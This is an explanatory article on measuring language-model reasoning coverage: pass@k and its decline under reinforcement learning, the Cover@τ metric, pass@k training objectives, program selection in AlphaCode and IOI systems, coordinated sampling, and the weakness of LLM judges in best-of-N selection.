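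Having fewer routes to the right answer does not by itself reduce coverage. If a model used to have three routes to the right answer on a problem and now always reaches it by one, its pass@k on that problem is 1. Coverage falls when training makes correct answers rarer on other problems.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests how that could happen. If the model solves a problem with probability w, a group of eight outputs contains no correct one with probability (1 − w)^8. That is 43% when w is 0.1 and 92% when w is 0.01. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the problem does not move the model towards a solution. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and may make the rare solution even less likely before training samples it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* also reports that lost variety on solved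 problems spreads to unsolved ones.

Zhou points out that perfectly optimizing the exact expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, would raise the success rate on every problem where w is above zero. On this account, the damage comes from small groups and shared weights.

### What the experiments found

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper by Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), reported that pass@k fell during fine-tuning as pass@1 rose, and that reinforcement learning did not restore it. In their longer paper on weight ensembling, they fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to rephrased GSM8K and MATH problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. The hundred outputs sampled for each GSM8K problem also became more alike in their final answers,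 their sequences of arithmetic operations and their meaning. Much of this narrowing therefore happened before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen, pass@k at larger k could still decrease.

The reported pass@k estimates are too low because they come from putting the observed success rate directly into the formula for independent attempts. The error is largest for rarely solved problems. Early checkpoints probably have more such problems, so the true decline may be somewhat steeper than reported.

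The effect was weaker in a more general setting. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems, then tested it on the 2024 AIME contest. Pass@16 and pass@32 grew more slowly than before but did not fall.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained versions of each on six benchmarks, drawing 128 or 1,024 samples per problem depending on the benchmark. The trained models led at small k, and the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Coding and visual problems gave similar curves.

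They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. At several stages, they tested it on another 821 Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
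| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve an Omni-MATH problem on its first attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 attempts. The differences on MATH-500 were only four or five problems.

The paper's own comparison of six training algorithms doesn't fully support its claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k on every benchmark. At k = 256, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500, and three were slightly ahead on the Omni-MATH test problems. Whether the base model overtakes a trained one seems to depend on how long the training lasts and how hard the problems are, and on easy benchmarks its lead may be too small to measure.

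### Lucky guesses

If a problem has few possible answers, a model that guesses will eventually match the answer key. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (a different paper from the *Beyond Pass@k* about unit tests). One of their test sets, on probability, has only 30 different answers. The base model reached a pass@k of 1 on it with 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly among those answers would match the key on 99% of the problems within 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would match 64% of them within 1,024 attempts.

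Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by reading the worked solutions to problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions for five of the base model's six remaining problems and four of the trained model's six. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed on coding problems, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

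Guessing probably inflates the base model's lead on mathematics problems with short answers, but it can't explain the whole effect.

### Lost variety and lost ability

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable, token by token, as the base model's. If training had only made the outputs less random, this should have restored the lost coverage. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains at most part of the gap. The test is not decisive, because a higher temperature adds randomness at every token and may do little to bring back a particular approach to a problem.

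Coverage can also suffer when a model's weights haven't changed. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. Filling in the most confident tokens first raises pass@1, but coverage then levels off early. Filling in positions at random gives worse single outputs but larger gains from repeated sampling. Fang, Liu and colleagues prove that a confidence rule limits variety. If the model fixes a token only when its top choice has at least 95% probability, and there are 50,000 possible tokens, it has on average fewer than 2.1 effective choices per token. A plateau in coverage therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the knowledge it needs.

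Part of the disagreement is about what "lost" means. Suppose training cuts the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%, so the problem will probably count as unsolvable, even though 30,000 attempts would solve it 95% of the time. A realistic number of attempts is therefore unlikely to produce a solution, but the experiment can't show that the model is incapable of producing one.

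The same caution applies to Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the base model sets an upper limit for the trained model. On AIME, the trained 7B model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved. In the range of coding problems they list, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. The evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but there is too little of it to establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

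Further training does not have to narrow coverage. Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its coverage was above the base model's at every k they plotted. Dang and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost pass@k by averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, which also improved pass@1. The recovery doesn't show whether the late checkpoint had kept the missing solutions, since the early one could have supplied them.

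### Replies about the size and cause of the drop

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent collapse. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. These results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' curves because most of those curves cross well beyond ten attempts.

Studies disagree about how longer training affects coverage. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum. In Yue and colleagues' table, however, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. Dragoi and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which coverage grew in some domains and shrank in others.

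*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Once a model solves a problem often enough that at least one of k attempts will almost certainly succeed, more training on that problem cannot raise pass@k, but it can still make the outputs less varied. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning did expand coverage, but this overtraining hid the gain. If this explanation is right, the choice of problems matters more than the number of training steps.

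Zhou tested a remedy along these lines. The method applies GRPO only to problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the model close to the base on the others. On Omni-MATH, it reached a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. However, the scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal on both benchmarks, although Zhou reports 1,000 training updates and the matching row in their table is for 150 steps. Zhou also counts more lost problems in the rarely solved group (654 on average) than among all problems (201), which is impossible if both counts refer to the same set. The result is not an independent replication, and another group should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

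Zhou says that adding solutions the base model lacks would take another method, such as distillation, search or tool use. Yue and colleagues similarly suggest letting models interact with an environment over several turns. Neither paper tests tool use.

Pass@k can also stay the same when the variety of a model's outputs changes. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared two training methods that moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions. On GSM8K, the two methods' pass@8 and pass@32 scores did not differ by more than noise. A stable pass@k is therefore weak evidence that training has preserved a model's range of outputs.

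### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting how reliably a model solves problems as well as how many it ever solves. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that the model solves with probability at least τ. In the invented case, model A's Cover@τ is 0.5 for every τ above zero. Model B's is 1 up to τ = 0.1 and 0 above that.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For one problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is 0 when p is 0, and its derivative is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so we can recover it by integrating the derivative from 0 to p:

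1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, for τ from 0 to p.

The integral collects the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from every threshold τ that the problem meets. If we average over all problems, the share that meets each threshold is Cover@τ, so

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The weights add up to 1, and the share of the weight below any τ is 1 − (1 − τ)^k. With k = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, so pass@1 is the plain area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards zero:

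| k | Half of the weight is below τ = | Weight below τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.067 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | more than 99.9% |

The curves cross at the seventh attempt because B beats A only at thresholds up to 0.1, and k = 7 is the first value that puts more than half of the weight there. The formula also implies that if one model has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. So whenever two pass@k curves cross, one model is better at low thresholds and the other at high ones.

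Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms and tested it on five kinds of problem from the OMEGA benchmark that differed from the training problems. The starting model solved 14.9% of these problems with probability at least 0.2 and 1.1% with probability at least 0.8. After GRPO, these shares rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the threshold. On a set of integration problems, GRPO had a higher pass@1 than PPO (59.7% against 57.9%), but PPO solved more problems at τ = 0.8 (55.7% against 48.7%).

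A high threshold filters out guesses, but it also filters out sound solutions that the model rarely finds. If software can verify the result, as with code, one success in a thousand attempts may be valuable, but Cover@0.2 does not count it. Low thresholds need many samples, because a problem with a success rate of 0.005 yields no successes in 100 samples 61% of the time. To separate guesses from rare solutions, an evaluator has to check the reasoning. CoT-Pass@k, which Dragoi and colleagues credit to Wen and colleagues (2025), requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct.

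### Training on pass@k directly

If ordinary training sacrifices coverage, a developer could reward the model for pass@k instead. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, a paper from November of that year, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. The argument starts from the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. For one problem with success rate p, the chain rule gives

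gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p.

So on any single problem, training on pass@k pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on pass@1, but with a different strength. The multiplier is the weight from the Cover@τ formula, evaluated at τ = p. For k = 8, it is 3.8 when p is 0.1, 0.06 when p is 0.5, and less than a millionth when p is 0.9. The signal therefore disappears on problems the model already solves reliably. It also disappears on problems the model almost never solves, because the sampled outputs contain no successes to learn from, even though the multiplier is close to k.

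Yu argues that pass@k remains useful as a diagnostic, because a low pass@1 with a high pass@k means that the model can reach correct solutions but gives them little probability.

Yu's claim that the two gradients point the same way holds for each problem separately but not for a whole training set, because the two objectives weight problems differently when summing their gradients. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can do harm. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the training data included 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones, and the pass@k objective gave the hard problems more than 10^28 times the weight of the easy ones. The resulting gradient pointed against the pass@1 gradient, so a small step to raise pass@k would have lowered pass@1.

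Researchers who train models on pass@k see the shift towards hard problems as the benefit. Walder and Karkhanis, who proposed one such method in 2025, argue that ordinary training rewards each output separately and so neglects what a set of outputs can achieve together. Zhipeng Chen, Qin and colleagues argue in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that pass@1 rewards lead a model to settle on safe, familiar outputs.

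Their method scores each group of outputs with the usual pass@k estimator. The formulas, as *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) restates them, allow a direct comparison with GRPO. With eight outputs and k = 4, the advantage of a correct output is:

| Correct outputs in the group | Ordinary GRPO | Pass@k Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 or more of 8 | above 0 until all are correct | 0 |

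A lone success gets 2.6 times the advantage of a success in a half-correct group under GRPO, and 8.3 times under Pass@k Training. With the latter, when five or more outputs are correct, every set of four contains a success and the problem stops influencing training. Yu criticises this vanishing signal, but it would also prevent the overtraining that Yuan and colleagues blame for the loss of coverage.

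The Pass@k Training paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when trained on pass@k, explored more widely on the Enigmata puzzles and kept improving in later training, overtaking the same model trained on pass@1. This suggests training on pass@k for a stage and then returning to pass@1, which would also limit the conflict between the two objectives. It would not help with problems the model never solves, since neither objective can reinforce a solution that never appears.

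## Ten submissions chosen from a million programs

In a programming contest, the judges' hidden tests can show whether a program is correct, but wrong submissions lose points and some contests limit the number of submissions. A system that writes a million programs therefore has to choose a few to submit. DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to reach the level of an average competitor this way. Later systems have scored far higher, and AlphaCode now matters mainly for its selection method, which several of them kept in some form. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measures how much that method contributes.

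### How AlphaCode narrows the pool

AlphaCode generates up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. To vary them, it writes half in Python and half in C++, and it adds a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "number theory", to each prompt. A version with a billion parameters, limited to ten submissions from 1,024 samples per problem, solved 13.5% of problems when every sample got new random tags. It solved 11.9% when all samples for a problem shared one random set of tags, and 13.3% when they used the problem's true tags.

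The system then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail. Over 99% fail, and on about a tenth of problems none pass. On others, thousands of programs can remain, and many of them do the same thing in different code.

To find these near-copies, a second model generates new test inputs from the problem description. The correct outputs are unknown, but the method only needs to compare the programs with one another. AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 surviving programs on 50 such inputs and groups those whose outputs match on all of them. It submits one program from the largest group, then one from the second largest, and so on up to ten. If there are fewer than ten groups, it takes another program from the largest group.

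This amounts to a majority vote with ten winners. Li and colleagues found that choosing from the largest groups first worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave more alike than incorrect ones, which can fail in many ways.

### The n@k measure

Li and colleagues report their results as n@k, the percentage of problems that a system solves when it draws k samples per problem and submits n of them. 10@k is therefore top-10 success on a pool of k programs. When n equals k, the system submits every sample and the measure becomes pass@k, which is the upper limit for any method of selecting from that pool. When the system picks its ten at random from the unfiltered pool, 10@k equals pass@10, regardless of the pool's size.

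To estimate n@k, the researchers drew a larger pool of K programs and counted how many passed the example tests and how many were correct. They then simulated drawing k of the K programs, submitting up to n at random from those that passed the example tests, and checking whether any was correct. They averaged the results over many repetitions. The simulation needs only the two counts, but it doesn't work with grouping, because the groups depend on which programs are drawn. For results with grouping, they reran the grouping on five subsets of each size.

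The largest model, with 41 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Samples per problem | Validation, no grouping | Validation, grouping | Test, no grouping | Test, grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | not reported | not reported |

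Both columns without grouping still use the example tests. The gains from grouping are consistent but small. The test set has 165 problems, so the gain of 1.9 percentage points at 100,000 samples is about three more problems solved.

The billion-parameter model gives better evidence, because the researchers trained several copies of it. Grouping made almost no difference at 1,000 samples (12.2% against 12.4% without it), but it raised the score from 21.5% to 24.1% at 100,000 and from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million. This makes sense, because only about ten of 1,000 samples survive on average, and the system can submit nearly all of them. The large model's four-point gain at 1,000 samples on the validation set fits this explanation poorly, but it may be noise, since it comes from a single trained model and 117 problems.

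The benchmark is also more lenient than a contest. Li and colleagues examined one accepted program for each of 50 problems and found that 4% were wrong and 46% were wrong or too slow. They therefore submitted programs to Codeforces, a contest website with its own judge, for ten recent contests. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average.

The researchers repeated this evaluation twice on the same samples, in a new order, with new test inputs and without the limit of ten submissions. On one easy problem, AlphaCode failed in the first run, succeeded after 345 wrong submissions in the second, and succeeded after seven wrong submissions in the third. The pool contained correct programs in all three runs, so the difference came entirely from selection.

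### Three hundred copies of one wrong program

Suppose 1,000 programs have passed the example tests. Thirty are correct and behave identically. Another 300 are near-copies of one wrong program, and a scoring model rates them above all the others. The remaining 670 are wrong in 134 different ways, with five programs for each. The programs form 136 groups, and the correct group is the second largest.

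| How the system picks ten programs | Chance that at least one is correct |
| --- | --- |
| Ten highest scores | 0% |
| Ten at random | 26% |
| One from each of the ten largest groups | 100% |
| One from each of ten random groups | 7% |

The ten highest-scoring programs all make the same mistake, so nine of the submissions are redundant. Ten programs chosen at random are all wrong with probability 970/1,000 × 969/999 × … × 961/991 = 0.736, which leaves a 26% chance of success.

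Grouping alone makes random selection worse. The correct programs are 3% of the pool, but they form only one of 136 groups, or 0.7%. A system that ignores group sizes loses the information that this behaviour was common. Submitting one program per group succeeds only if the correct group ranks in the first ten. If the system ranks groups by their best score, the group of 300 copies comes first, so the correct group makes the first ten only if at most eight other groups rank above it.

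According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), AlphaCode 2 filters out about 95% of up to a million samples, keeps the ten largest groups of those that remain, and submits the program that a scoring model rates highest in each group. In the example, the scoring model's mistaken preference would waste one submission instead of ten. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, but it also had a much stronger language model, and the report does not separate the effect of that model from the effect of the selection method.

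### When grouping fails

Ranking by size works badly when correct programs are rare. If the 670 other wrong programs formed twelve groups of 50 and 70 groups of one, the correct group of 30 would rank fourteenth. Ten submissions from the largest groups would all fail, while ten programs chosen at random would include a correct one 26% of the time.

Something like this seems to happen at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks that earn partial credit, and allows 50 submissions per problem. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, drew 5,000 programs per subtask from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the 2025 contest. They compared several ways of spending the submissions:

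| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
| --- | --- |
| Random programs, no grouping | 300.10 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Groups ranked by an AI tournament | 446.75 |

In the tournament, a language model compares one program from each of two groups and picks the better one. Each group plays ten matches and is ranked by its number of wins. The judge model makes mistakes, but it can recognise a good program in a small group, which counting the group's members can't do. These figures come from a single run on six problems, but a gap of nearly 150 points is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that on hard problems most of the benefit comes from the ranking.

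Samadi and colleagues also report that the best program was in one of the top 50 groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks. The contest's standard is stricter because it allows 50 submissions for a whole problem, or about eight per subtask if they are spread evenly.

Grouping can also fail because the test inputs do not separate correct programs from wrong ones. In the example, suppose the popular wrong program fails only on a corner case that appears in 1% of random inputs. With 50 inputs, the chance that at least one exposes the difference is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. If none does, the correct programs merge with the 300 copies. A random pick from the merged group is then correct 9% of the time, and a pick by score is always wrong. With 256 inputs, the chance of separating them rises to 92%.

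However, Samadi and colleagues found that using more inputs made the groups purer but also smaller and more numerous, which left more groups to rank. Extra inputs can also split the correct programs into separate groups. Li and colleagues point out that correct programs may behave differently on an invalid input, since the problem doesn't specify how to handle it. A similar split can occur on valid inputs when a problem accepts several answers, as about a quarter of their validation problems do. Both kinds of split make the correct group smaller and lower its rank.

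A looser similarity rule has the opposite problem. GenCorrect, the method in Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, picks ten programs that are far apart on a similarity score and assigns every other candidate to the nearest of them. It then submits one program from each group. Since there are never more than ten groups, a correct program can easily end up with wrong ones that resemble it. A difference of one character can decide whether a program works, so any rule based on how the code looks is risky here. (Written ideas have no outputs to compare, so grouping them requires a threshold for textual similarity.)

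The first round of GenCorrect gives some idea of how many points selection can lose. On the 2025 IOI problems, Ficek and colleagues' larger model scored 343.9 with ten submissions per problem, chosen from up to 200 programs. Submitting all of them would have scored about 505. Their smaller model would have scored only 461 with every program submitted, but it beat the larger model after selection, with 360.6.

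GenCorrect uses feedback to make up the loss. After each round, the model is given the list of subtasks its submissions solved and uses it to write new programs. The larger model scored 502.0 after five rounds. A version adapted for the 2026 contest scored 535.4 under the contestants' time and submission limits, above the best human score of 498.27, although the run was unofficial and unsupervised. These attempts depend on one another by design, so none of these scores measures the coverage of independent samples.

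A stronger generator can also reduce the need for grouping. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system that competed in the 2024 IOI. It generated 10,000 samples per subtask, grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs, and scored 213 points. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, and 10,000 submissions would have scored 362, so the selection method achieved a little over a quarter of the possible gain over random selection. A later model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems without grouping. In this run, which took place after the contest, the researchers generated 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. They give no score for random selection from o3's samples, so it is unclear how much this rule helped.

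### Coordinating the samples in advance

Grouping removes repeats only after the model has used computation on them. A sampler can instead coordinate its attempts so that fewer repeats occur. This is the approach of *QuasiMoTTo* (July 2026), by Li and colleagues at Stanford, a different group from AlphaCode's.

The method treats sampling as picking a point on a line from 0 to 1. It divides the line into one segment for each possible first token, with lengths equal to the model's probabilities. The segment that contains the point determines the first token. The method then divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and continues until the output is complete. Every possible output therefore has its own segment, whose length is the output's probability, so a uniformly random point selects each output with the same probability as ordinary sampling.

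Ordinary sampling picks k separate random points, which can fall close together. The main version of QuasiMoTTo, called lattice sampling, spaces the points evenly and moves them all by one random shift Δ:

uᵢ = (i − 1)/k + Δ, for i from 1 to k,

where a point that passes 1 wraps around to 0. Each point taken alone is still uniformly random, so each output is still an exact draw from the model. Only the relation between the outputs has changed. After picking the points, the software can generate all k outputs in parallel.

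If the correct outputs for a task occupy one segment of length 0.1, ten evenly spaced points always include exactly one inside it. Coverage at ten attempts is then 1, compared with 0.65 for independent samples. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. So

pass@k ≤ min(1, kp)

for any sampler whose individual outputs follow the model's distribution. The possible improvement over independent sampling is largest when k is about 1/p, and it is small on very easy or very hard tasks.

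Evenly spaced samples can do worse than independent ones if the correct outputs lie in several segments. Suppose the correct outputs occupy 0 to 0.05 and 0.5 to 0.55. With ten points spaced 0.1 apart, either both segments receive a point or neither does, each with probability one half. Coverage is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.65 for independent samples. Such an exact alignment must be rare in practice.

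A second version, stratified sampling, avoids this risk. It divides the line into k equal parts and picks one random point in each. If a share pᵢ of part i is correct, all attempts fail with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). The shares average p, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so this probability never exceeds (1 − p)^k. In the two-segment case, stratified sampling gives coverage of 0.75.

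The Stanford researchers tested the samplers on four kinds of puzzle: arithmetic targets, mazes, Sudoku and one-dimensional grid patterns. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned the smaller one on 50,000 solved examples per task. Lattice sampling matched the coverage of independent samples with 25% to 47% fewer attempts and often came close to the upper bound. Stratified sampling and a third version, which spreads the points separately at each token position, gave smaller gains.

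The samplers also helped with reinforcement learning on mazes and Sudoku. With them, GRPO reached the same pass@1 in about half as many training steps, because fewer groups of eight outputs were all correct or all wrong.

These puzzles have answers of at most 280 tokens in a compact notation, so different segments usually contain different answers. With long reasoning or contest programs, thousands of segments may contain the same solution in different words, so spreading points over them may not produce different solutions. The researchers describe this as an open problem, and they did not test programming contests. Coordination also can't remove repeats of a program that the model gives a high probability. If a wrong program has a probability of 0.3 and occupies one segment, 1,000 evenly spaced points will produce it 300 times, so a contest system would still have to group its programs.

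### Estimating coverage for coordinated samples

The average success rate of a coordinated batch still estimates pass@1 without bias. But the pass@k formula from the first section fails because it averages over every set of k attempts in a larger batch. With lattice sampling, four points picked from a batch of eight are usually unevenly spaced, unlike the four points the sampler would produce in a batch of four.

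Suppose the correct outputs occupy one segment of length 0.25. A lattice of four points always puts one in the segment, so the true pass@4 is 1. An evaluator who draws eight points finds exactly two correct ones, next to each other. The usual formula gives

1 − C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70 = 0.79.

This is too low for lattice sampling and too high for independent sampling, where the true value is 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.68.

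The evaluator can fix this by using only subsets with the right spacing. From eight points in order, the evaluator takes the first, third, fifth and seventh as one set and the other four as a second. Each set contains one of the two neighbouring correct points, so both succeed and the estimate is 1.

The general method, which the researchers call a dyadic bootstrap, starts with N points, where N is a power of two. To estimate pass@m for a smaller power of two, it takes every (N/m)-th point. Numbering the points from 0 and starting at point r, the selected points are

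Δ + r/N + j/m, for j from 0 to m − 1,

again wrapped around at 1. The spacing is 1/m, as it would be in a new lattice of m points. The starting position, Δ + r/N, is uniformly random because adding a constant to a uniformly random position on a circle leaves it uniformly random. Each subset therefore has exactly the distribution of a new batch of m attempts, and the share of subsets that contain a success is an unbiased estimate of pass@m.

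The other versions need different subsets. For stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the ordered points into m equal blocks and picks one point at random from each. For the token-level version, the evaluator splits the sequence into consecutive runs of m points.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. A lattice of 64 points has only eight valid subsets of size eight, while the ordinary formula averages over more than four billion subsets. At m = 64 there is only one subset, so each task contributes a single success or failure. A more precise estimate then requires new batches or more tasks.

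## An AI judge picking one of four chatbot answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key or test suite, so a system that samples several answers needs another way to choose one. Developers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads each answer and gives it a score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much better this works than picking an answer at random.

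The study covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four answers. Two come from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. The judge, which the paper names as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the other three. Each answer also has a reference score, and "perfect selection" means always picking the answer with the highest one.

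Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average reference score. The judge's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, while a random pick would manage about 25%. Yet its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough to start using the judge.

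### Agreement between prompts and within them

The correlation of 0.47 comes mostly from differences between prompts. On some prompts all four answers are poor, and on others all four are good. A judge that gives low scores to the first group and high scores to the second will agree with the reference scores across the dataset, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to the same prompt.

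To separate the two kinds of agreement, write each score as the prompt's average plus the answer's deviation from that average. Prompt averages account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If r_b is the correlation between the averages and r_w the correlation between the deviations, the overall correlation is

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_b + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_w = 0.77 r_b + 0.22 r_w.

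Landesberg measured r_w at 0.27, so the second term contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that ranked the four answers at random could still reach 0.41.

The overall correlation can also rise while the judge's choices stay the same. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to match the reference scale better. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the same winner. Including a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge had become no better at telling the other four apart.

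The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide to recovery. Suppose that, within a prompt, the judge's scores S and the reference scores O are both standard normal with correlation ρ. Then O equals ρS plus noise independent of S. If the judge picks the answer with the highest S, the noise averages to zero, so the expected reference score of its pick is ρ times the expected highest S. The expected highest O equals the expected highest S, since O and S have the same distribution. Recovery therefore equals ρ, however many answers there are.

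This formula predicts 27% for the main study, compared with the measured 21.0%. It also works fairly well for five other judges that Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
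| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

In ordinary best-of-N sampling, all the answers come from one model. Landesberg tested this on only 24 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off.

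### Ties, and which model was the judge

In the main study, the judge gave both answers in a pair the same score 67% of the time. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for first place, so the system chose among them at random.

The judge used only about 20 different scores. Landesberg blames this coarse scale, but how unevenly the judge used the scores probably matters more. In a simulation in the same paper, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Real judges' scores bunch together. In a small public sample from an earlier study of Chatbot Arena prompts, Sood (2026, *From Scores to Signs*) found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

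Breaking ties does not improve accuracy much if the judge has no real preference among the tied answers. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score every answer five times and averaged the scores. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Ties also make it hard to tell when to consult a better judge. The gap between the top two scores was almost always zero, so a small gap was a poor guide to which prompts needed one. Asking the judge for a range instead of a single score worked better. Consulting the reference scores on the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the possible benefit over choosing prompts at random, compared with 5% when choosing prompts by smallest gap.

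Some ties are probably correct. In Sood's sample, the judge called 12 of 14 pairs ties when both answers came from the same model and instructions, but only 2 of 20 when one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Every prompt in Landesberg's study has one same-source pair among its six, so the 67% includes some cases where the two answers were about equally good.

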